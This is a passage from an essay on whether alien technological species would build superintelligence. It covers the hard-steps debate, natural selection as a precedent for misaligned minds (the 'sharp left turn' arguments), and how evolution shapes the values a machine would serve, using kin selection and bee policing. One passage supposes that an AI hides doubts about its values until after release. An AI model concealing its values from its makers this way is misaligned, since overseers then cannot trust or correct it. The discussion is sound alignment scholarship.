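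Powell estimates that cumulative culture, the building up of knowledge across generations, depended on thirty or forty separate adaptations, some of which evolved for unrelated reasons. Walking upright, for example, freed the hands millions of years before our ancestors made much use of them. Humans probably had language, imitation and close cooperation for hundreds of thousands of years before their culture began to accumulate in earnest. For about 99 per cent of their existence, she says, they had roughly the ecological impact of other social carnivores, and at one point there may have been only about two thousand breeding adults. The John Templeton Foundation's summary of the project behind her book *Contingency and Convergence* concludes that complex minds are probably common wherever complex multicellular life is, but that technological species are probably rare.

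The long delay before farming is some evidence that it began by an extraordinary accident, but the climate could also explain the delay. People in several parts of the world took up farming independently within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age, which looks more like many groups responding to a better climate than like one accident.

Scientists have had much the same argument about the whole history of life. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's lifetime, although nothing obvious connects the pace of evolution to the life of a star. He reasoned that if intelligence usually evolved in much less time than a star's lifetime, we should find ourselves on a younger Earth, and that it would be a coincidence if the two times were usually about the same. He concluded that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than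 a star lasts. On most planets, time would run out before intelligence evolved, and on the few where it did evolve, it would tend to appear late.

In the "hard-steps" model, evolution has to pass through n steps that are each unlikely to happen in the time available. The chance of completing them all by time t is roughly proportional to tⁿ. On planets where they are all completed, the last step therefore comes, on average, n/(n + 1) of the way through the habitable period, which is 75 per cent for three steps and 80 per cent for four. Recent estimates of how long Earth will remain habitable put our arrival about 70 to 80 per cent of the way through, which fits the model well.

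Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that there may be no hard steps. Humans may have arrived late because Earth could not support them earlier. People cannot live permanently with much less than 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen, and the air has reliably held that much for only the last 9 per cent or so of the planet's history. A step that seems to have happened only once also need not be improbable. The first lineage to take it may crowd out later attempts, or the other cases may have died out without leaving a trace. Biologists long thought, for instance, that complex cells had acquired photosynthesis directly from bacteria only once, until they recognised that an amoeba had done something very similar about 100 million years ago. Only three such species are known, and if they had lived and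 died out a billion years earlier, we would probably never have found out about them.

The same could apply to human intelligence, since our ancestors may have driven rivals such as the Neanderthals to extinction. Mills and colleagues claim to offer a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not to have refuted it. The dispute bears on how many technological species there are, but not on what share of them build a superintelligence. Clever creatures without cumulative culture do not meet the definition of a technological civilisation, so they are not exceptions to the universal claim.

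Creatures that accumulate knowledge but cannot make fire are a harder case. *The Oxygen Bottleneck for Technospheres* (Balbi and Frank, 2023) reports experiments in which paper would not burn in air with less than about 16 per cent oxygen and was hard to light below 18.5 per cent. Animals the size of the smallest mammals probably need only about 12 per cent. On a planet with an oxygen level between these limits, a species could evolve intelligence and language and make simple tools, but be unable to light a furnace. Copper melts at 1,083 °C and iron at 1,535 °C, so such a species would have great trouble working metal. Earth may have been unable to sustain fires for tens of millions of years around 200 million years ago.

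Intelligent life in an ocean would also have trouble making fire. *A Bayesian Analysis of Technological Intelligence in Land and Oceans* (2023) says that strong chemical reactions in some oceans might replace fire, but that nobody has identified a concrete example. Balbi and Frank mention focused starlight, volcanic heat and natural nuclear reactors as other sources of heat, though none is as portable or as easy to master as burning wood. A species without fire might have poetry, law and mathematics for a million years and never make a transistor. Olev Vinn questions whether advanced intellect has to lead to technological civilisation at all, and warns against assuming that the human path is the norm.

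Other species might develop technology and then lose it, or stop advancing. Bostrom sorts humanity's possible futures into extinction, recurrent collapse, a plateau and a posthuman condition. Extinction rules out a superintelligence, but collapse may only postpone one. If a civilisation has a 10 per cent chance of building a superintelligence each time it rises, the chance that it builds at least one in fifty rises is over 99 per cent.

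A plateau could last much longer. Vinge described a scenario in which computers stop improving before they can match a brain, because individual nerve cells do far more computing than most people assumed. He pictured this as a golden age with no further progress. Such a low limit is hard to believe now that machines solve famous open problems in mathematics, at least for a species with access to similar materials.

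### Enhancing or uploading the makers

A species might also try to become superintelligent itself. It could alter its genes, connect its brains to computers, or copy its minds into software (uploading). Vinge thought this kind of intelligence amplification was probably easier than building a mind from nothing, since evolution had already solved the hardest problems. Amplification also seems to avoid the alignment problem, because the new mind would start with the old one's values instead of learning them from a proxy.

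That is a considerable advantage, but it holds fully only at the start, because each improvement could alter the mind's goals. Suppose the species reaches superintelligence in a hundred small upgrades, each with a 1 per cent chance of damaging some value without anyone noticing. The chance that at least one upgrade does so is about 63 per cent. An upgraded mind might also see no reason to undo the damage. The species could reduce the risk by testing each upgrade on a few volunteers and keeping some members unaltered to judge the results, but this would work only while the unaltered members could still understand and restrain the others.

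As with a machine, extra speed alone carries less risk, but it may not add much understanding. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind would reach any human insight even after a thousand years at high speed. He also noted that a mind that lived indefinitely would end up repeating itself unless it kept growing, in which case it might eventually feel little kinship with the person it had once been.

Enhancement also creates a problem between members of the same species, because an enhanced person may keep their earlier values and still do great harm to others. Unless everyone improves at the same rate, the first to improve will be much more capable than the rest, who will depend on their goodwill. Vinge feared a "rather sinister elite". He argued that humans carry millions of years of evolutionary baggage that makes them treat competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might be more benign.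 Amodei similarly worries that attempts to make people more intelligent could also make them less stable or more eager for power.

How serious this would be depends on the species. In a species whose members rarely fought over rank, or were all nearly identical, a few enhanced members might be safe. In a species like ours, the unaltered majority would be in much the same position as the makers of a superintelligent machine. They would have to make sure that a more powerful mind continued to care about them. Shared ancestry would help, but they might have no right to inspect or edit that mind.

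Enhancement would not remove the temptation to build machines either. Cleverer people could build a superintelligence more easily, so the chance that they build one in any given decade might rise. They might also be better at aligning it, which is the best argument for enhancing the makers first. A species that took this route would still have to do alignment work, first on its own members and then on anything they built.

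## Whether natural selection succeeded or failed as a maker of minds

An evolved species thinking of building a superintelligence might look to its own evolution as an earlier case of a process that made minds. Natural selection kept whatever genes spread best, and it produced people who care about food, friends and music and rarely think about their genes. If that counts as misalignment, every evolved species has an example of it in its own history.

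The standard in this comparison is inclusive genetic fitness, roughly how well an individual's genes spread through its own offspring and through relatives who share them. One can ask whether minds produced by a process that rewards one thing end up wanting that thing, even though selection has no goals and so, strictly speaking, nobody can be misaligned with it. In an early essay on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky describes what complete success would have looked like. People would have sex only to reproduce, eat because they had reasoned that reproduction requires food, and give up sweets as soon as sweets harmed their reproductive prospects.

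### Condoms and sweeteners

Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, predicts that AI will at some point take a "sharp left turn", when its abilities start to work far outside the situations it trained in but its good behaviour does not. His main precedent is human evolution. Our ape ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, which served their fitness well enough. Their descendants learned to reason about almost everything, including genetics, but they did not start eating and mating for the sake of their genes, and they invented condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing.

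Soares thinks a mind's abilities can improve while its goals diverge from the standard it was trained on, because only the abilities are reliably corrected. Many different tasks teach the same lessons about thinking accurately. A hunter who misjudges how arrows fly will miss, whatever the meat is for. Nothing comparable corrects a goal that only happened to match the standard during training. Soares observes that clever people are often eager to make their beliefs more accurate, but not to replace their enjoyment of a good meal with calculations about reproductive fitness.

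Sweet food is the other stock example. As AI Frontiers' summary of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains, early humans who sought out energy-rich food were more likely to survive, but selection gave them a liking for the taste of sugar. Their descendants then invented sucralose, which is sweet and supplies no energy. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* points out that this example can also support the opposite conclusion, so ice cream would have been a better one. Where food is plentiful, a taste for sugar makes people obese, which harms their health and fertility, so a sweetener without calories may bring them closer to what selection favoured.

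Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *A lot of people want kids* that people want children, not copies of their genes. They imagine a safe treatment that replaces a child's DNA without changing the child's personality, and expect that nearly all parents would eventually accept it. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026) objects that selection favours heritable traits, whatever carries them, rather than a particular molecule. This is why animals don't fill their cells with spare copies of their DNA, even though the copies would be only a slight burden. On this view, parents who passed on their traits through some other chemistry would still be doing what selection favours.

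That is a good answer to the example about DNA, but it doesn't address other examples. Steven Byrnes (2025) remarks in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* that if people really cared about fitness, they would bid their life savings for the chance to be a sperm donor.

### Eight billion people

Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, thinks these arguments judge people by their motives when only the outcome matters, which he measures by something like the number of copies of human genes. If a typical great ape species counts as a mild success, humans have done more than ten thousand times better. He thinks people who consciously calculated fitness would probably have been a worse design. Human drives work in layers, so the species still thrives when some of them fail in many individuals. A few people, such as nobles obsessed with their bloodlines, deliberately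 pursued something close to fitness.

Several readers replied that Cannell uses the wrong measure of success, because selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whether or not the species grows. Kaj Sotala's *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023) uses an example from a textbook, in which some bushes evolve trunks and kill their neighbours by shading them. Trees spread, but once every plant is a tree, they shade one another and put resources into wood that once went into fruit.

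Suppose, for illustration, that a plant with a trunk always leaves 5 per cent more offspring than one without, but that shade reduces every plant's offspring by 10 per cent once all of them have trunks. If each bush left exactly one offspring before trunks appeared, each tree now leaves 1.05 × 0.9 = 0.945. Trunks have spread to every plant, but the population now shrinks by 5.5 per cent a generation. After a hundred generations, less than half of 1 per cent of it remains.

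Cannell answers that selection also acts on larger groups and whole species, and so builds up defences against genes like these. His critics accept that this happens but think it is much weaker than selection within a species. By their standard, most people fall well short, since they could easily have more children.

Katja Grace defends a still broader standard in *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* (2024). She suggests that selection in the widest sense favours whatever continues to exist, and that humanity has a decent chance of lasting a very long time and spreading through the galaxies. One reader replied that this is only instrumental convergence. That is the most damaging objection to the view that selection succeeded, because makers usually want something from a machine that it would not pursue anyway.

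A machine that outlived its makers and filled the galaxy with copies of itself would do very well by Grace's standard, though its makers might have hated the result.

### The missing ruins

Cannell's second argument is that if brains that became intelligent usually stopped serving reproduction, we should find traces of species that grew intelligent and then died out because they stopped breeding, such as intelligent dinosaurs or ruined elephant cities. He knows of none. He concedes that our own survival proves little, because if such failures were very common we would not be here. But we could have existed in a world full of other species' ruins, so the absence of ruins is still some evidence for his view.

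How much this shows depends on how many species had the chance to fail. Suppose that k species before us became as clever as humans, that each had a probability f of ceasing to breed, and that we would have found the ruins of any that did. Then:

chance of finding no ruins = (1 − f)^k

If there were ten such species and f were one half, the chance of finding no ruins would be about 1 in 1,000, so the absence of ruins would be strong evidence that f is lower. If there were no such species, we would find no ruins whatever the value of f.

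The second case looks much more likely. An earlier species that became clever and went on breeding should have left more traces than one that died out, and we have found traces of neither. The simplest explanation is that hardly any lineage becomes that clever, as Powell's work on the many adaptations behind human culture also suggests. Cannell could answer that an earlier successful species would have taken over the planet and prevented us from evolving, so we could not have found one. The absence of ruins from species that died out would then be some evidence, but its strength would still depend on how many species had the chance, which we don't know. Ruins also decay, and a city from the age of the dinosaurs might leave little that is recognisable.

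### Contraception and falling births

With no earlier cases to count, the debate is about humans, and mostly about their birth rates. Yudkowsky argues that human behaviour stayed in line with fitness through the invention of farming and diverged only when many new technologies, including contraception, arrived in quick succession. Sotala disputes this history, arguing that people limited their families long before modern contraception, by infanticide and neglect if they had no other means. Foragers, for whom children were a burden, had small families, while farmers, for whom children were useful, had large ones. In Sotala's view, people evolved a way of weighing children against other things and still use it under new conditions. Cannell notes that forerunners of the condom are at least five thousand years old.

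This makes the condom less of a turning point, but it does not show that small families still increase fitness. Spacing out births may have helped foragers raise more surviving children, whereas a rich couple who stop at one child will have fewer descendants than they easily could.

Most countries now have fewer than the roughly 2.1 births per woman that keep a population steady. According to *On the Use and Abuse of Malthus* (2025), a post on a historian's blog, forecasters expect world population to peak at around 10.5 billion later this century. The post also argues that Thomas Malthus mistook the rapid growth of his time for a general law, when it was an early phase of a change that each society has so far gone through only once. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* urges similar caution about the decline, which is no more certain to continue than the growth was.

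Selection might even reverse the fall in birth rates. Suppose 1 per cent of people belong to families in which each couple raises three children, while other couples average one and a half. The minority doubles relative to everyone else each generation and becomes a majority after seven generations, or a little under two centuries. But this works only if the children keep their parents' preference for large families. One of Cannell's readers argued that these differences are mostly cultural, and that wider society can change them. Two centuries is also a long time when technology is changing quickly.

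### How genes keep brains roughly in line

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller likens genes to humans and the brain to a superintelligence. Genes act far more slowly than the brain they help to build and cannot track what it is doing. They affect its choices mainly by building circuits that make some things feel good and others bad. The brain then learns to get more of what feels good.

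Miller illustrates this with a simulation that David Ackley and Michael Littman published in 1991. Their creatures lived in a virtual world of food, obstacles and carnivores. Each creature had a network that chose its actions and learned during its life. A second network, fixed by its genes, determined what counted as a reward. In the first generations, the second network usually rewarded harmful behaviour, so the creatures learned to do things like run towards carnivores. After many generations of deaths, the surviving networks rewarded the right things, and learning began to help.

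Miller also explains why selection did not give animals a wish for fitness. An animal choosing a mate can't wait to see how many grandchildren it will have, and many invertebrates die before they see their young. A single drive to maximise fitness would have to rely on weak clues that arrive very late, and other animals could exploit it. Selection instead produced separate drives such as hunger, fear, lust and parental love, each tied to something that correlated with fitness at the time. According to a comment under Soares's *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), evolutionary psychologists have held this view since the late 1980s, when Leda Cosmides and John Tooby argued that animals carry out adaptations and do not pursue fitness itself.

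Miller argues that brains now serve their genes fairly well because lineages whose brains served their genes poorly died out. He takes the enormous number of failures as a warning, since humans could not survive nearly as many failures with AI. One reader answered that selection solves every problem by trial and error, whether an engineer would find it easy or hard, so the number of deaths does not show how difficult the problem is. That is right, but a maker who relied on trial and error alone would still have to survive the errors.

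### Training a genome and training a mind

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, thinks the comparison between natural selection and AI training provides almost no evidence about AI. Selection adjusts genomes, which are instructions for building creatures that learn. Each creature then learns for a lifetime without correction from selection, and most of that learning is lost when it dies. AI developers, by contrast, adjust the mind itself at every step of training.

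Pope uses this difference to explain the sudden rise in human abilities. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a twenty-year generation, while selection makes one. Once culture let people pass on even a ten-thousandth of what they learned, knowledge could build up about a hundred thousand times faster than genes could change. AI training has no comparable bottleneck to remove.

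The difference also affects what we can learn from contraception. On Soares's reading, selection trained humans on the savannah and they then misbehaved in the city. Pope replies that people in the two settings come from separate training runs, because modern people form their values in modern childhoods. Their behaviour therefore cannot show how one trained mind responds when its surroundings change. This is only partly convincing, because women who had already grown up when the contraceptive pill arrived in 1960 began taking it within a few years, so the same minds did face a new option.

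Two later replies add to Pope's case. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, argues that selection could not have aimed human motives at genetic fitness, because until recently no human had the concept. Language models learn what honesty and harmlessness mean early in their training, so these ideas are more likely to shape their motives, though Carlsmith still expects those motives to be strange in some ways. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* adds that direct evidence about AI systems should now outweigh any analogy, just as nobody would estimate the casualties of a war in progress from the average of past wars.

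Others think Pope goes too far. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that a past event can still be evidence after we understand why it happened, and that Pope's standard would rule out most arguments from past cases. Byrnes agrees with Pope that selection is a poor model of AI training, and replaces it with a fictional designer called Ev. She designs human drives and human learning by hand, tests her people in Africa 100,000 years ago, finds that they reproduce well, and leaves. When she returns in 2025, she finds video games, hormonal contraception and drugs that suppress the hunger she gave them.

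The story doesn't say what Ev wanted, so we can't tell whether she would be pleased, but she would certainly be surprised. Her people kept inventing things, and each invention gave them choices that her tests had never covered. An AI that could make discoveries on its own would surprise its makers in the same way. The story avoids Pope's objection because Ev designs a learner and its rewards, much as engineers do. Its weak point, as Byrnes accepts, is that Ev stayed away for 100,000 years, while the makers of an AI could watch and correct it as it went.

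### Which parts would apply to other species

The gap between motives and fitness should be close to universal. A species can hardly evolve a wish to spread its genes before its members have any idea of heredity, and by then they already want other things. Miller's point about late feedback also applies wherever young take time to grow up. Both arguments concern how selection works, and the only evidence for them comes from one planet.

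The gap between behaviour and fitness depends more on the species. Contraception appeals to humans because they enjoy sex, which can lead to a long pregnancy and years of child care. A species that released its eggs into the sea and craved a large brood as strongly as people crave sugar might never want contraception. This is guesswork, and such a species might find its own way to satisfy the craving without having offspring, perhaps by filling its nurseries with lifelike models of young.

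Cannell's evidence from population numbers is weak because almost any civilisation that asked the question could cite it. A species has to breed successfully for a long time before it has cities, laboratories and people to argue about alignment. Whoever asks whether natural selection succeeded will therefore probably belong to a populous species, whatever happens to its birth rate afterwards.

A process that selects minds by some standard can produce minds that do not aim at that standard. This modest conclusion holds for every maker of minds, and even *The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts it. How often the goals come out wrong depends on the method. A species that made its machines by generating millions of random designs and keeping the best scorers would have more to learn from its own evolution than one that trained a single mind and checked it along the way.

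## How evolutionary history shapes the values a machine would have to serve

Natural selection is relevant to the alignment problem as a precedent for making minds, but it also shaped what the builders of a superintelligence want, and so what their machine must be aligned to. Two species could both succeed at alignment, using the same methods with equal skill, and each could still find the other's machine monstrous.

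### Consciences for bees and termites

In the 1874 edition of *The Descent of Man*, Charles Darwin argued that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once its intellect came close to ours. Social instincts are always present, whereas hunger or anger passes and is hard to recall vividly. An animal that could think about its past would be miserable when it noticed that it had given in to a brief impulse at the expense of a lasting one. Once it could speak, the opinion of its community would strengthen the feeling.

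Darwin expected consciences to differ in what they approved of. If people grew up under the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried women would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering.

The philosopher Henry Sidgwick objected that a superior bee would surely aspire to a milder way of limiting its population than killing its brothers. Darwin doubted this, because many human societies had limited theirs by killing baby girls. His reply doesn't fully answer Sidgwick, because alignment includes serving what a machine's makers would want on reflection, and the people Darwin cited may not have reflected much on the practice. But a bee's reflection would have to start from what bees already care about, which might not include their brothers.

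A century later, the biologist Edward O. Wilson used termites to illustrate the same idea. Wilson (1979), in *Comparative Social Theory*, opens with a speech by an imaginary termite scholar whose ancestors grew to ten kilograms and learned to write in scent. The scholar considers the principles of morality mostly self-evident and universal. They include the love of darkness, the sanctity of the caste system, the evil of individual rights and the joy of being eaten by one's nestmates when sick. The scholar says that some biologists of its species have suggested these principles merely reflect the peculiar evolution of termites, which has caused a major academic controversy.

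In *Moral Philosophy as Applied Science*, Ruse and Wilson (1986) argue that moral feelings grow out of inherited biases in the way minds develop. For example, children who live closely together before the age of about six rarely feel attracted to each other as adults, even when they are unrelated and their families want them to marry, as in Israeli kibbutzim and in Chinese households that raised a boy with his future bride. Ruse and Wilson think incest taboos grew out of this bias. A species with a different history would have different biases, so it might regard cannibalism, incest and the killing of parents as highly moral.

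How much evolutionary history shapes a species' values depends on how much of morality is inherited. *The Biological Roots of Morality* maintains that moral norms are products of cultural evolution, like political institutions and the arts, and that they often agree with our biological tendencies but don't have to. If so, we could infer less from a species' ancestry about what it wanted from its machine. Wilson accepted that culture changes values quickly, but thought genes would always constrain culture to some extent.

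Wilson also considered the opposite possibility, that only one evolutionary route leads to a civilisation. That route might require sight and hearing, a body large enough to carry ten billion nerve cells, and a social life like that of mammals. All civilisations would then be roughly human, and their machines might have roughly the same values to serve. He very much doubted this, but nobody can check because we know of only one civilisation.

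### Debunked values and the choice of a target

Makers who understood their own evolution might wonder whether their values deserved to be built into anything. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, raises this worry against moral realists, who think there are truths about value that do not depend on anyone's attitudes. Natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. If that influence was unrelated to the independent truths, our values could match them only by luck. If it was related, realists presumably have to say that grasping moral truths helped our ancestors have offspring. A simpler explanation is that people who cared for their children left more descendants, whether or not caring for them was right, and the termite scholar could explain the appeal of cannibalism in the same way.

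Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, answers by taking two cases for a claim such as "pain is bad". If the claim is true, selection led us to a true belief by making us dislike pain, and the realist can accept a connection between selection and truth. If it is false, the realist can accept that selection led us astray. Evolution adds no new worry for the realist in either case. This is a neat defence of realism, but it gives little help to a species choosing what its machine should value, because the species does not know which case it is in.

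Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, work out what evolutionary debunking arguments mean for the choice of what to align a machine with. Makers might align it with their own preferences, with the result of a procedure such as a vote, or with a moral standard they state outright, such as benefiting all sentient beings. They might also point to a standard without stating its content, for instance by telling the machine to follow whatever moral theory is true.

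The most ambitious debunking argument holds that all our values come from a process that moral truth did not influence, and are therefore mistaken beyond repair. Telling the machine to follow the true moral theory would not help, because choosing that standard is itself a value judgement. More modest arguments attack particular values, such as the desire for retribution or favouritism towards one's own species, so the machine's makers could discard those and keep the rest. Dale and Saad point out that even a doubtful argument can affect how confident makers should be in their values, and therefore what they should build. They do not claim that any of the arguments succeeds.

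A debunking argument changes the target of alignment only when it would change the makers' minds on reflection. Someone who learns that their love for their children is an adaptation usually goes on loving them. Someone who learns the same about their distrust of foreigners may try to overcome it. Another species might keep both attitudes or drop both. Street concludes that moral facts depend on the attitudes of those who make moral judgements, and so would have been different if evolution had gone differently. On her view, the termites would not be mistaken in having their machine serve termite morality.

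The machine might also come across these arguments itself. Dale and Saad expect that hiding them would fail, because the premises are scattered throughout an advanced system's training material. A system that noticed a gap might infer that someone had removed the arguments because they would have changed its values. Training it to accept the good arguments is also risky, because a machine that learned to reject prejudice against other species as mere tribalism might go on to reject loyalty to friends and family for the same reason. It might also hide its doubts until after its release, like a child in a strict religious home who waits until she has left to explore hers. Any evolved species would face this difficulty to some degree, since the origin of some of its values could cast doubt on them.

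### Hamilton's rule

The bees' sacred duty looks arbitrary, but biologists can partly derive it. Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, set out a mathematical model of how selection acts on behaviour between relatives, and the rule that now carries his name says that a tendency to help spreads when

rb > c

Here c is the cost to the helper and b is the benefit to the recipient, both counted in offspring, and r is relatedness, the probability that a gene in one individual is shared by another through common descent. Suppose that helping costs an animal one offspring:

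| Recipient | r | Helping spreads if the recipient gains more than |
|---|---|---|
| Clone | 1 | 1 offspring |
| Full sibling | 1/2 | 2 offspring |
| Half-sibling | 1/4 | 4 offspring |
| Stranger | 0 | no gain is large enough |

Hamilton wrote that an animal following the rule would give its life to save more than two brothers. Help between strangers can still evolve if the recipient is likely to return the favour, because the helper then gains in the end. A clone would do well to help another clone even without any return, whenever the recipient gained even slightly more than the helper lost.

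Hamilton's rule describes what selection favours, and animals need not know anything about it. *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* tested the rule on robots with evolving genomes and found that it always predicted the outcome correctly, even though the robots broke several assumptions that biologists usually attach to it. Researchers still disagree about how much the rule explains. *The inclusive fitness controversy* notes that in its most general form it covers every case of natural selection, including those that don't involve family.

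Relatedness could also affect how much a species cares about the distant future. In a sexual species, an individual is related by 1/2 to a child, by 1/4 to a grandchild and by about 1/1,000 to a descendant ten generations on. Wilson thought this dilution helped explain why people hoard wealth for their own families but feel a vague, impartial goodwill towards distant generations, provided it requires no sacrifice. In a species that reproduced by cloning, the tenth generation would be as closely related to its ancestor as the first. Its members might want their machine to plan for the far future with the urgency people feel about their children's schooling. This is guesswork, since selection can favour such concern only if it makes a difference to the descendants.

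### The worker bee's nephews and brothers

A fertilised honeybee egg becomes a female, with genes from both parents, and an unfertilised egg becomes a male, with genes only from its mother. Workers cannot mate, but they can still have sons by laying unfertilised eggs. The males a colony raises are therefore some mixture of the queen's sons, who are the workers' brothers, and the workers' own sons.

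If a queen mated only once, her workers all have the same father. Half of a worker's genes came from him, and because he had only one set and passed all of it to every daughter, her sisters share all of those genes. The other half came from the queen, and a sister has an even chance of sharing each of them. Sisters are therefore related by 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. A sister passes on half of her genes to her son, so the worker is related to this nephew by 3/8. A brother has no genes from the worker's father and an even chance of sharing each gene she got from the queen, so she is related to him by 1/4. A worker should therefore prefer to raise a nephew rather than a brother.

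If the queen mates with n males and uses their sperm equally, most workers are only half-sisters, and the average relatedness of a worker to another worker's son falls to

1/8 + 1/(4n)

Her relatedness to her brothers stays at 1/4, because it never depended on the father.

| Queen's mates | Worker's own son | Another worker's son | Queen's son |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
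| 3 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

If the queen has two mates, a worker should be indifferent between nephews and brothers. With more than two, the worker does better by destroying other workers' eggs, which biologists call policing. She would still do best by laying her own eggs, so every worker has reason both to lay eggs and to stop others from laying. *A Test of Worker Policing Theory in an Advanced Eusocial Wasp* gives the queen's relatedness as 1/2 to her own sons and 1/4 to her workers' sons, so she should oppose her workers' egg-laying however many mates she has had.

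Honeybee queens mate with many males, and their workers police one another by removing eggs that other workers lay. In *Male Production*, Ratnieks describes an experiment in which researchers moved eggs into the cells of other hives. All fifteen colonies removed more of the worker-laid eggs than of the queen-laid ones. Only about one male honeybee in a thousand is a worker's son. Policing has a drawback, because workers sometimes destroy the queen's eggs by mistake. In *Killing and replacing queen-laid eggs*, they removed 9.6 per cent of her eggs from male cells over two days, though she later replaced most of them.

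Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006) asked whether workers in such species refrain from laying because they are generous or because laying would be pointless. They compared the honeybee with nine species of wasp. Honeybees destroyed 98.4 per cent of worker-laid eggs, after allowing for the normal losses among the queen's eggs, and only 0.07 per cent of workers had active ovaries. In a paper wasp, *Polistes chinensis*, policing was 41 per cent effective and 32 per cent of workers had active ovaries. Across the ten species, fewer workers reproduced where policing was stricter, and more reproduced where workers were more closely related. In honeybee colonies that had lost their queen, where policing stops, about 36 per cent of workers had active ovaries. Much of the selflessness of the hive seems to depend on enforcement.

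It is less certain whether relatedness explains which species police. Hammond and Keller (2004), in *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, examined 50 species of ants, bees and wasps and found no significant link between relatedness and who produced the males. In 30 of the 43 species whose workers were more closely related to each other's sons than to the queen's, workers still produced less than a tenth of the males. They proposed that egg-laying workers harm the colony too much, because they fight over rank and lay eggs when they could be gathering food. Ratnieks summarises a later comparison of 109 species that did find a link. Workers policed in all seven species where they were more closely related to the queen's sons than to each other's, and in only seven of the other 34 species with behavioural data.

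Relatedness therefore seems to matter, but it isn't the only factor. *Sociogenetic Organization of the Red Honey Ant (Melophorus bagoti)* reports a colony whose queen had mated about three and a half times, after adjusting for unequal use of sperm. Workers in such a colony would be expected to prevent one another from breeding, yet they were the mothers of twelve of its eighteen males.

Members of a colony can want different things, so a machine aligned with the colony would have to serve conflicting interests. Intelligent honeybees, for example, would have to decide whose sons their machine should help to raise, and the queen and each worker would prefer a different answer. *Mechanisms of social regulation change across colony development in an ant* notes that only groups of clones escape this potential for conflict.

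### Caring about outsiders

Hamilton's rule explains care for relatives, but many people also care about strangers and animals. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, Yudkowsky and Soares trace this partly to primates' shortcut of using their own brains to model one another. They suggest that our ancestors evolved this ability to work out who was a friend and who was about to betray them. Modelling other people's feelings also stirred the ancestors' own feelings, which is why people wince when someone else drops a rock on their toe. This led to sympathy, and friendship, romance and family love blurred into a more general goodwill.

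Evolution could have solved the same problem differently. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine aliens who were good at mathematics before they began to live in large groups. Selection might have given them exact instincts about kinship, so that they felt differently towards an individual who shared 50 per cent of their ancestry than towards one who shared 12.5 per cent. They would cooperate with everyone else only by explicit agreement. Yudkowsky and Soares would be sad but not shocked if only one alien species in a hundred cared about outsiders like us.

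Darwin objected to an older version of the shortcut. Adam Smith and Alexander Bain had argued that seeing someone cold or hungry revives our own memories of cold or hunger, and that we help to relieve our own discomfort. Darwin replied that this cannot explain why we feel far more for someone we love than for someone we are indifferent to, since the sight of suffering should revive the same memories in both cases. He proposed instead that animals direct sympathy only towards members of their own community. His objection also applies to the modern version, because similar brains may explain how one creature can feel another's pain, but they don't explain whose pain it feels.

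Soares has suggested what that might be. He thinks the wide concern found in humans required three conditions at once:

1. Sociality: success depended on more than the close family.
2. Limited calculation: our ancestors could not work out exactly what each dealing with another person was worth to their genes.
3. Speed: all this changed too quickly for selection to narrow the circle again.

Experiments with animals bear mostly on the first condition. In *The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation*, Burkart and colleagues (2014) gave the same test to 24 groups of primates from 15 species, including human children. An animal could pull a handle to bring food within reach of the rest of its group, but could not reach the food from where it stood. Marmosets, tamarins and children often pulled the handle for others, while chimpanzees did so only occasionally. The best predictor by far of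 how often a species helped was how much help mothers received in looking after infants. Chimpanzees live in groups and are cleverer than marmosets, but chimpanzee mothers raise their young largely alone.

*Sex-specific effects of cooperative breeding and colonial nesting on prosociality in corvids* (Horn et al., 2020) reports a similar test on eight species of the crow family. When a bird landed on a perch, it tipped a seesaw that brought food to the others but not to itself. Birds gave more in species where helpers join the parents in raising chicks. In species that nest in colonies, males also gave more, but females did not. Since birds and primates evolved their social lives separately, the agreement between the two studies suggests that shared care of the young tends to produce generosity, and that living in groups is not enough.

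Both studies measured generosity towards familiar companions, so they cannot show whether an animal would help a stranger, let alone a member of another species. They also compared living species without altering how any of them raises its young. Honeybees are a reason not to read too much into the pattern, because workers raise the colony's young together but also eat the eggs that their sisters lay.

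The bees also cast doubt on the second condition. They favour the right eggs without calculating relatedness, even when researchers move the eggs into an unrelated hive, so they must be responding to some sign of who laid an egg. A sign of kinship that is reliable and easy to detect can therefore replace calculation. Our ancestors seem to have relied partly on who grew up with whom, which is unreliable when unrelated children share a home, as the kibbutz children showed. Wide concern may have depended less on limited intelligence than on signs of kinship that were easy to mistake. No experiment has tested the third condition, since that would require tracking a species' circle of concern over many generations.

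Human values also depend on accidents of culture. *Human Values Are Contingent* argues that Christian belief in the equality of souls played a large part in ending slavery, and that a different species probably would not have reacted to the same ideas in the same way.

Most octopuses meet none of the social requirements. They live alone, and in most species the mother guards her eggs without eating and dies at about the time they hatch, so the young never meet a parent. Darwin supposed that unsocial animals feel sympathy only for their own young. An intelligent octopus might want food, a safe den and to be left alone, and might see no reason why a machine should care about anyone else. But a technological civilisation has to pass on knowledge, and octopuses that taught one another for thousands of years would no longer be solitary in the sense that matters to their values. They might learn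 to cooperate by contract without coming to enjoy one another's company.

### Whether simpler or more uniform wants would help

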